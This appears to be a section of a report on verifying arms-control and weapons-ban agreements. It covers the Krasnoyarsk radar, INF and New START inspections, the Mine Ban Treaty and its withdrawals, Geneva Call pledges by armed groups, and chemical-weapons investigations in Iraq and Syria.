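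In 1988 a Soviet official publicly offered much the same deal while still denying the violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A formal review of the treaty ended in deadlock that August. The United States said new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

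American officials also had to decide how much demolition was enough. In a State Department memo of September 1988, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie wanted the two antennas and the buildings under them destroyed, but thought the power supply might stay. Large radars take longer to build than the rest of a missile defence, so the negotiators of 1972 had counted on their construction to give early warning of a violation. If the Soviets kept the buildings, they could finish a new radar sooner, and the United States would have less warning.

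Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to remove the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, although two years earlier he had signed the memo on how to trade the station away. Evidence of dismantling appeared the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

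The violation was visible early because the radar was enormous, could not move and took years to build, and because the rule covered where it stood and which way it faced. Even so, satellites missed the first few years of construction, which the Los Angeles Times blamed on cloud and the long Arctic night. The confession took six years, but the detection was still timely, because it left about four years to respond before 1987, when analysts expected the radar to start working. The radar never went into operation.

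Moscow confessed because the unfinished radar had become an obstacle to two Soviet goals. Gorbachev was seeking a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and Moscow hoped to preserve the ABM Treaty as a restraint on Reagan's plans for missile defences in space.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Many of these missiles were on vehicles that could hide in a forest, so counting silos was no longer enough. A total ban made checking easier because finding even one missile would prove a violation, so nobody needed an exact count.

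The treaty brought large-scale party-on-party inspection, in which the parties inspect one another directly, to nuclear arms control. Each side listed its missiles and bases. The other side's inspectors checked the list, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned at short notice to make sure the bases stayed free of banned missiles. Each side could make 20 of these return visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, 185 in all.

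A factory at Votkinsk in Russia posed a harder problem because it had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked similar from outside. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for 13 years and checked the traffic leaving it (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made motors for a banned American missile.

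The inspectors stayed outside the production buildings. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, looked inside them, and could have a few missile canisters opened each year. They could check what left the factory without seeing how it was made, which eased the trade-off between transparency and security. The Soviet Union also agreed to slide open the roofs of its SS-25 garages when the United States asked, so that satellites could photograph what was inside.

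Neither side complied perfectly. But in a December 1988 report, the US government said the Soviets had resolved, or were resolving, the violations it had raised under the new INF Treaty (Reagan Library (1988)). The report still listed the Krasnoyarsk radar as uncorrected. The INF violations were smaller, and correcting a procedure is less embarrassing for a government than demolishing a radar it has spent years defending.

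### Counting warheads under New START

The START I treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. It expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011. For the 14 months in between, neither side could inspect the other's long-range forces. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, warned Congress that without a treaty the United States would have no insight into what the Russians were doing.

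New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A separate limit of 800 also counted launchers not in use, to stop either side from keeping a large reserve it could quickly bring into service. The two governments exchanged full data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, and notified each other when one moved or changed status. They also exchanged telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, from up to five tests a year (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*).

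Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile at short notice and the host removed its nose cone. The inspectors counted the warheads under covers that hid their design, then compared the count with the number the host had declared for that missile.

A small number of such checks can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose that a government puts extra warheads on a fraction f of its missiles, and that inspectors choose n missiles at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

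1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the government cheats on 20% of its missiles, ten random inspections in a year have an 89% chance of finding at least one violation. If it cheats on 5%, the chance is 40% in one year and 79% over three. Real inspectors don't choose entirely at random and can't inspect submarines at sea, but the method is still well suited to catching violations large enough to matter.

The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them, and inspections never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He promised to respect the limits but stopped exchanging data and notifications. The United States withheld its own information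 in return.

American intelligence still had satellites, but its conclusions became less exact. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that successive American reports found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. In the 2024 report, the United States said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly for part of it. Inspectors could have counted the warheads on a suspect missile. Analysts using satellite images could count launchers well but had to estimate how many warheads each one carried.

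### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, ten years after the last banned missiles were eliminated. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until 2017, when it also reported that Russia had deployed it.

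The treaty let a country test a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if it intended the missile for ships or aircraft. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the 9M729 this way and had then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked illegal alone, but together, he said, they let Russia develop a missile that broke the treaty.

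The Krasnoyarsk radar's violation was visible in photographs, but the evidence of the 9M729's range was in flight data that American agencies kept secret to protect their sources. For years, the allies therefore had to take much of the accusation on trust. NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation only in December 2018. The next month, Russia displayed a canister and launcher and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but nobody could confirm that range by inspecting a stationary missile. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including installing a launcher in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

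The Trump administration announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended on 2 August. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Russia had its missile and was no longer bound by a treaty its generals disliked. Krepon suggests, as speculation, that the generals had wanted to recover what Gorbachev gave away.

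### What has remained since February 2026

New START could not be extended again under its own terms. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament six days later that Russia would keep within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States made no such promise. A senior State Department official said on 17 February that he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to observe the limits, according to RFE/RL.

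Neither side appears to have abandoned the limits. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association as saying he knew of no American breach of the old limits. Russia's ambassador in Geneva said in July that the United States was not yet officially discussing an increase in warheads, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Kimball has no access to the bases, and the Russian state owns Sputnik, but a Russian envoy had little reason to understate an American build-up.

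Monitoring now depends on satellites and other intelligence. A separate 1988 agreement requires both countries to announce long-range missile launches in advance, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it. The promises not to interfere with satellites that watch missile bases, and not to conceal weapons from them, lapsed with New START. Two treaties on underground nuclear explosions still contain similar promises, but these protect only the monitoring of those explosions.

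The quickest way to expand an arsenal is to put stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers, and this is what satellites are least useful for detecting. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could load bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months.

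The two militaries agreed in February to restore high-level contact, but Kommersant reported in August that the governments were holding no arms control talks. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised in Shenzhen to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and gave no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

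### Whether the power to retaliate kept the limits in place

A common explanation for the record is reciprocity. If one side exceeds a limit, the other can do the same, leaving both poorer and neither with an advantage. Neither has to prove the violation to a court or an inspectorate. Lavrov's February promise is a pure example, since it depends only on American restraint.

Reciprocity fits the broad history better than it fits the individual disputes. The United States did not respond to the Krasnoyarsk radar by building an illegal radar of its own. It refused to sign new agreements and threatened to leave the ABM Treaty, which worked once the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted both the agreements and the treaty. Earlier Soviet leaders had kept building the radar despite the same American capacity to retaliate.

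A threat to respond in kind also fails to deter a government that would be happy for neither side to be bound by the limit. That seems to have been Russia's position on the INF Treaty by 2019. Many American officials wanted to leave as well, because China had never joined and was building missiles of the same kind. In 2002 the United States preferred to have no limit on missile defences. It left the ABM Treaty legally, with six months' notice, to build defences that Russia could not afford to match.

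The dispute over New START exposed another weakness. Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Ukraine, and the United States could take no equivalent step within the treaty to change his mind. It fairly withheld data in return, but this left both sides knowing less about each other, and reciprocity works only if each side can see what it is supposed to match.

The limits may also have held because neither country badly wanted to exceed them. Both already had enough warheads to destroy the other, and both had planned their new missiles around the treaty's numbers. An extra hundred warheads would have cost money and changed little. With arsenals that large, a violator could not gain a decisive advantage before the other side responded, so both countries could tolerate slow detection and years of argument. Ten months is a short time to expand a nuclear force, so the record since February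 does not yet show whether the two countries are restraining themselves or simply have no interest in expanding.

China's smaller arsenal makes reciprocal limits harder to arrange. China has several hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand, so equal limits would either let China expand greatly or require the other two to cut heavily. Trump said in November that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons, and that he would find this hard to do.

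## The landmine ban and pledges by armed groups

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has 162 members and no inspectorate. Most members cannot watch each other's mines or answer a violation in kind, whereas the United States and Russia could do both with missiles. An antipersonnel mine, which explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, is too small for a satellite to count, and a country that catches another cheating gains little by laying mines of its own. Members have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million mines, and private campaigners have done much of the monitoring of compliance.

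### A complaints procedure unused for 26 years

Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, though they can ask the other members for more time for clearance. Each government reports every year on its stocks, minefields and progress, and a small support unit in Geneva helps with the work. The treaty also requires members to punish violations under their own laws. More than 50 have not passed suitable legislation, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

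Under Article 8, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request clarification through the UN secretary-general, and the accused state has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to a meeting of all the members, which can authorise a fact-finding mission, according to a guide by VERTIC (2002), a London organisation that studies verification. Up to nine experts may then enter the country at 72 hours' notice and stay for two weeks. A majority vote is enough to send them, so no accused state can block an investigation alone. By contrast, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention.

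The treaty took effect in March 1999, and nobody used this procedure until July 2025. Members preferred to raise concerns quietly. When Yemen acknowledged in 2013 that its forces had laid mines near the capital in 2011, other governments pressed it to investigate but did not invoke Article 8. Members also set up a five-member Committee on Cooperative Compliance, which considers "objectively and informally" whether an allegation is credible.

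Thailand was the first to make a formal request. On 16 July 2025 a mine injured Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border, and a week later another soldier lost a leg. Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of recently laying the mines. It sent its request on 24 July, as the two armies began four days of fighting. Cambodia said the mines were old ones on its own side of the border, and replied formally only in October, well after the 28-day deadline. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most.

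The informal route was awkward too, because Cambodia was one of the compliance committee's five members in June 2025 (Committee on Cooperative Compliance, *Preliminary Observations*, 2025). At a meeting in December, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for an independent fact-finding mission, to be arranged with the secretary-general's help. Cambodia told the meeting that it had not laid a mine since joining the treaty (Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority, *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8*, 2025).

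Almost a year later, the campaign's next annual report still described mine use on that border as reported but unconfirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Experts could probably have dated the mines within days if they had reached the sites in July. By the time Cambodia replied, the two countries had fought over the accusation.

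### Campaigners in place of inspectors

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of organisations, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in bringing about the treaty. In 1998 it decided to do its own monitoring of the ban. More than a dozen researchers, helped by local campaigners, cover over 30 countries for its annual report, *Landmine Monitor*. They compare governments' declarations with news reports, official statements, casualty records and photographs. A committee of campaigning organisations reviews the drafts, and governments can send corrections.

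The campaign says that this is not a formal inspection regime. Its researchers do not enter war zones and have no right to visit army depots. But mines leave evidence that outsiders can collect. Injured people go to hospital, and deminers dig up mines that have not exploded. Factory markings on mines in Ukraine showed that Russia had made some of them as recently as 2021. A mine's design is hardly worth keeping secret, so publishing this evidence does little harm to an honest government.

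The researchers oppose antipersonnel mines, and governments that support the ban pay for much of their work. They have still reported violations by Ukraine, whose government has the sympathy of many of those donors. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers posted pictures of mines dropped from drones, and the 2026 report used such posts as evidence that Ukraine was making and laying antipersonnel mines. It also named a volunteer group that had mass-produced 3D-printed mines since at least June 2025, as TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026) noted. TASS is a Russian state news agency with an interest in the story, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the same report, also says that Ukraine violated the treaty.

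Destroying stockpiles is the ban's clearest success. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying theirs, and 157 of the 162 members say they have none. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines. These figures come largely from governments' own declarations, and a hidden stockpile could go unnoticed for years if nobody used it.

The 2026 report confirms that only one member government, Ukraine, used mines. It also lists Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, which are outside the treaty, as users, and says the United States may have used them. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 and up almost half from about 4,700 in 2022. Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties. Syria had 1,602, many of them people returning home after the Assad government fell.

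The casualty total is a poor measure of compliance because it includes people harmed by unexploded shells, and because a mine may kill someone decades after a soldier laid it. The breakdown for 2024 is more informative. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of that year's 6,279 casualties, while improvised mines caused 2,077. Armed groups, which are outside the treaty, make many of the improvised mines.

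### Pledges from groups that cannot sign treaties

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty, so members of the campaign founded Geneva Call in 2000, a Swiss organisation that persuades armed groups to accept the same rules. A group that signs its "Deed of Commitment" accepts a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, including improvised ones that a victim sets off. The group also promises to destroy its stocks, help with clearance and order its fighters to comply. The Canton of Geneva keeps the signed document in its archives. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* stresses that signing gives the group no legal recognition. This lack of recognition makes it easier for governments to tolerate the scheme.

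By September 2017, 49 armed movements had signed pledges against landmines, according to Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017). The organisation said they had mostly kept these pledges.

On paper, the Deed gives Geneva Call more access than the Mine Ban Treaty gives anyone in peacetime. The text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) requires signatories to allow visits and inspections wherever mines may be present. In practice, groups report on what they have done, and Geneva Call follows up with visits and looks into allegations from governments, journalists and local people. It cannot force its way in, so it needs the group's cooperation, and often the government's as well, because the army may control the roads into rebel territory.

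The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines, was an early test of the pledge. It signed in March 2000, but *Landmine Monitor* reported that its fighters kept using mines. Geneva Call sent its first verification mission to the Philippines in January 2002 to address the front's compliance. The front signed a new pledge that April and remained in the scheme. Geneva Call's heaviest penalty was to publicise the violations and end the relationship, but that would also have ended its visits to the front. Keeping the front involved was probably the better choice, although it meant the front faced little penalty for breaking the pledge.

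Other signatories have acted on their pledges. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed 20,493 stockpiled mines in total, according to Geneva Call. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement renounced mines in 2001, while still a rebel movement, and took South Sudan into the treaty within months of independence in 2011 (Geneva Call's *South Sudan*). Many groups lack the skills to destroy mines safely. Geneva Call (2007) told treaty members that the Polisario Front was the only signatory able to destroy its mines safely with almost no help, and that mines left in storage might be stolen or abandoned.

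The effect of the pledges is harder to judge. According to a Geneva Call progress report for 2007, 29 groups, nearly all the signatories at the time, had cooperated with monitoring, but only 21 had reportedly taken steps to enforce the ban among their own fighters, such as training or punishment. The groups supplied much of this information themselves. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) concluded that the scheme can improve compliance with at least some rules, and that the few treaty procedures covering armed groups are weak and unused. Bongard and Somer both had ties to Geneva Call, so their favourable conclusion about the scheme needs independent support.

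The Polisario Front, the Sudanese movement and the Moro front all wanted a state or self-rule, which fits the finding that rebels who seek legitimacy are easier to restrain. But such groups also hope to govern the land they fight over, so they have reasons not to mine it apart from any wish for legitimacy. A fair test would compare each signatory's mine use before and after signing with that of similar groups that never signed. Without that comparison, the Deed may mostly attract groups that were ready to give up mines anyway.

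The pledges have not ended mine use by armed groups. In the period covered by the 2026 report, such groups used mines in Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sudan and several countries in western and central Africa.

### Five withdrawals

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in selecting weapons. Finland followed in April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for changes in its security.

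All five gave the six months' notice the treaty requires. The Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. Until then, all of them had attended the treaty's meetings, voted for the annual UN resolution supporting it and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine.

The armed forces of Finland, Latvia and Estonia had recently advised that they could manage without mines. Finland's defence forces said in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces opposed withdrawal from the landmine ban, arguing that mines did little against mechanised troops, that soldiers would have to watch the minefields around the clock, and that modern weapons were more effective. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was no current need to leave, but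 three months later ministers recommended leaving.

Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, starting in 2026. That is about a quarter as many as all treaty members combined have destroyed. Polish officials have talked of laying them along the border and exporting them to allies. Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028.

At least 22 member states, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the campaign still considered the public reaction muted. Leaving was legal, and few European governments wanted to quarrel with allies who felt threatened by Russia.

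### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war ended. In its draft law, Ukraine argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from some treaties. When Ukraine signed the ban, it was relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it.

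The campaign's lawyers replied that the Mine Ban Treaty applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. In their view, its members accepted the ban precisely for situations such as an invasion. According to TASS's account of the 2026 report, the members concluded at a December 2025 meeting that the treaty has no provision for suspension and still binds Ukraine.

Ukraine's legal case looks weak, but the country kept making and using mines. The United States, which has never joined the treaty, had already supplied it with antipersonnel mines in late 2024. The treaty's members had no sensible penalty to impose. Ukraine received 28% of foreign donors' funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025, but cutting that money would have punished civilians, and a government fighting for survival would probably have accepted a harsher penalty rather than give up mines.

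### Whether the ban held only where mines were of little use

Governments seem to have stayed out of the ban when they expected to need mines. The countries that never joined include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, and several of them cite special security needs. Members that later felt threatened by Russia left or broke the rules. On this reading, the states that joined and complied were mostly those that had no use for mines.

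The advice of the Finnish, Latvian and Estonian armed forces complicates this. If the armed forces were right, their governments left the treaty without a clear military need, to keep their options open and to be seen to act. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign, said the governments wanted to show their people that they were doing something, and asked how mines could protect anyone against drones, according to the Russian news site The Insider. The ICRC points out that Iraq laid nearly nine million mines before the 1991 Gulf War and that its opponents breached the minefields within hours.

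Iraq faced a far better equipped army that controlled the air. Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, although they combined antipersonnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits. If antipersonnel mines are nearly useless, as the campaigners argue, governments gave up little by renouncing them, and their compliance is weak evidence that a treaty can stop a state from doing something it badly wants to do.

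Campaigners also point to Lebanon, which joined the treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the country had shown interest since the early 2000s but held back because of its security situation. Lebanon says it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and it has much mined land to clear, so the ban required less of it than of Finland, which has a long border with Russia.

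Governments fighting rebels are a better counterexample. In 2024 and 2025, armed groups laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The campaign's researchers did not report new use by any of those ten governments, although an army under attack could use mines to protect its bases. Some of those armies may have had better weapons, and mine use in remote areas can go unseen. Still, the ban seems to hold in some wars, even though it failed when member states feared a Russian invasion.

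Destroying stockpiles also slows a government that later decides to leave the treaty. Finland left in January 2026 but does not expect to start producing mines until 2028, and Poland has to buy new ones. Their neighbours learned of these plans from public announcements, well before any new mines were laid.

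## Chemical weapons and North Korea sanctions, with and without a monitoring body

The ban on chemical weapons and the sanctions on North Korea have each operated both with and without a monitoring body. They therefore allow a rough comparison that the Mine Ban Treaty, which never had an inspectorate, does not. The ban on using poison gas had no inspectors for seven decades, until a new treaty created a compliance body with some of the widest powers in disarmament. A UN panel monitored the sanctions on North Korea for 15 years until Russia ended it in 2024, and a group of governments now gathers the evidence instead.

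### Iraq's gas attacks under the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using poison gas and germs in war, but not making or storing them. Many states joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. The protocol has no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were members.

Iraq and Iran had both been parties to the Geneva Protocol for about half a century when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. By 1983 Iraqi forces were using mustard gas, and that November Iran complained to the UN. The protocol gave the UN no role, but the secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists to Iran in March 1984. They examined patients, visited the front and found an unexploded bomb. European laboratories identified mustard gas and tabun, a nerve agent. The team reported within two weeks of arriving.

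The specialists did not say who had dropped the bombs, and the Security Council condemned the attacks without naming anyone. In 1986 another team concluded that Iraqi forces had repeatedly used gas against Iranian troops, and this time the Council's statement named the Iraqi forces. Later missions confirmed further attacks.

Iraq faced almost no penalty for its chemical attacks during the war. The Council imposed no sanctions, and nobody needed to veto them because no permanent member wanted to punish Iraq. The Soviet Union and France were arming it, and the United States, which feared an Iranian victory, was giving it intelligence. Some Western governments restricted exports of the chemicals Iraq needed, but the attacks continued. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians.

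After the ceasefire that August, the Council promised "appropriate and effective measures" against anyone who used chemical weapons again. Iraq was gassing Kurdish villages in those same days. It refused to admit a UN team, and so did Turkey, where many survivors had fled. The Council took no measures. The earlier missions had succeeded because the victims' government let them in, but the UN had no way to reach the evidence when a government attacked its own people.

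Courts punished a few individuals much later. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas, of complicity in war crimes. In 2010 Iraq hanged Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had directed the attacks on the Kurds. Courts could try him only because the United States had overthrown his government.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans members from developing, producing, acquiring, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, the kind of inspectorate that the ban on biological weapons lacks.

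Each member must declare its chemical weapons stocks and factories. OPCW inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, seal the stores and watch the weapons being destroyed. They also visit commercial plants that handle chemicals with military uses, and they can investigate reports of a chemical attack.

The destruction of declared chemical weapons is the strongest evidence in favour of inspectors. Eight states declared a total of about 70,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* credits the OPCW with overseeing the destruction of all these stocks. The United States and Russia had owned nearly all of them, and each would have had good reason to keep some back if it could not be sure that the other was destroying its own.

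The record covers only what governments chose to declare. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. The following year, according to Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026), Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok on British soil, causing the death of Dawn Sturgess. OPCW laboratories confirmed the poison, but Britain identified the culprits through its own police and intelligence work. Russia denies responsibility.

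### Syria joins and keeps some of its weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month to avert the strikes, according to WTOP News' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors then had weapons to remove because the threat of force had brought Syria into the treaty.

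Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships took them out of the country in 2014, and the OPCW later confirmed that all of the chemicals and 27 production facilities had been destroyed. Even if Syria kept other chemicals, its forces could no longer use the ones it had declared.

The OPCW found gaps in Syria's declaration from the start. Between 2014 and May 2026 it raised 26 issues, of which only seven had been resolved, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The others concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared weapons. The inspectors knew that Syria's account was incomplete, but not where the missing weapons were.

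Syrian forces also kept using gas. They dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, from helicopters and used sarin in 2017. The OPCW sent fact-finding teams, which could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. Islamic State, which held part of the country, had also used chemical weapons, so it was not always obvious who was responsible.

### The veto that ended the joint inquiry

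In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. On 26 October 2017 it found the Syrian government responsible for releasing sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

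Russia, Syria's main ally, had vetoed an extension of the inquiry two days earlier. It vetoed two more extensions in November, and the inquiry closed. Russia correctly complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous. They relied instead on witnesses, videos and samples whose chemistry matched Syria's own sarin. A visit would have strengthened the case, but closing the inquiry did not make up for the lack of one.

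No member has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers in Syria itself. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) shows that the organisation was still reporting on that decision almost eight years later. The OPCW's new team issued its first findings in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. Those findings came three years after the attacks, whereas the joint inquiry had reached a conclusion on Khan Shaykhun in less than seven months, partly because the OPCW had to build a team from nothing after the veto.

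The OPCW's governing council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Latamenah and the rest of its stocks. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia and China voted against. The penalty was small for a government that had used chemical weapons on its own people, but Newsday reports that no member had received it before.

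Heavier penalties required Security Council approval. Russia and China had vetoed a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in 2014 and sanctions over chemical attacks in February 2017. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that the United States launched air strikes without the Council after the Khan Shaykhun attack and again after a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Both strikes came within about a week of the attack, long before any international team had named the attacker. The first strike evidently did not deter the attack on Douma. Reports of gas attacks became rare after the second, but by then the government had recaptured most of the rebel areas where it had used gas.

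### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 Syria had declared, may have been involved in chemical weapons work. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026).

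In June, Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and empty munitions. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in September that OPCW inspectors had watched the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014 (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)).

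The inspectors have had far more help than under Assad. By November the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened previously closed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But much of the evidence may be lost. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after officials reported them to the OPCW. Syria's ambassador to the organisation told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

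Syria kept these weapons hidden for almost 13 years. As with the Soviet germ programme, the truth came out after the government hiding it lost power. Inspectors made it harder for Assad to claim to have complied, but they did not find his remaining weapons in time to stop him using gas.

French judges want Assad arrested over the Ghouta chemical attack, but he lives in Russia, where they cannot arrest him. Syria's UN ambassador said in September that the country was preparing its first trial over chemical attacks.

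### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention's challenge inspections are meant for cases like Syria's. Any member can request one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The host can cover equipment and restrict access to protect secrets, but it cannot refuse the inspection. Blocking a request requires a vote by three-quarters of the 41 members of the OPCW's governing council within 12 hours, so Russia alone could not have protected Syria.

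There is no public record of any OPCW member requesting a challenge inspection. Members asked the OPCW's staff in 2003 and 2008 to stay ready to carry one out (OPCW, 2025).

A government that suspects cheating has several reasons not to request an inspection. It would have to name a site, which might reveal how its spies found it. The host would have several days to empty the building, and if the inspectors found nothing, a guilty government could claim that they had cleared it. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. In Syria, inspectors would also have had to travel through a war under the protection of the government they suspected. These reasons don't explain why members have not requested inspections in peaceful countries they openly accuse of cheating.

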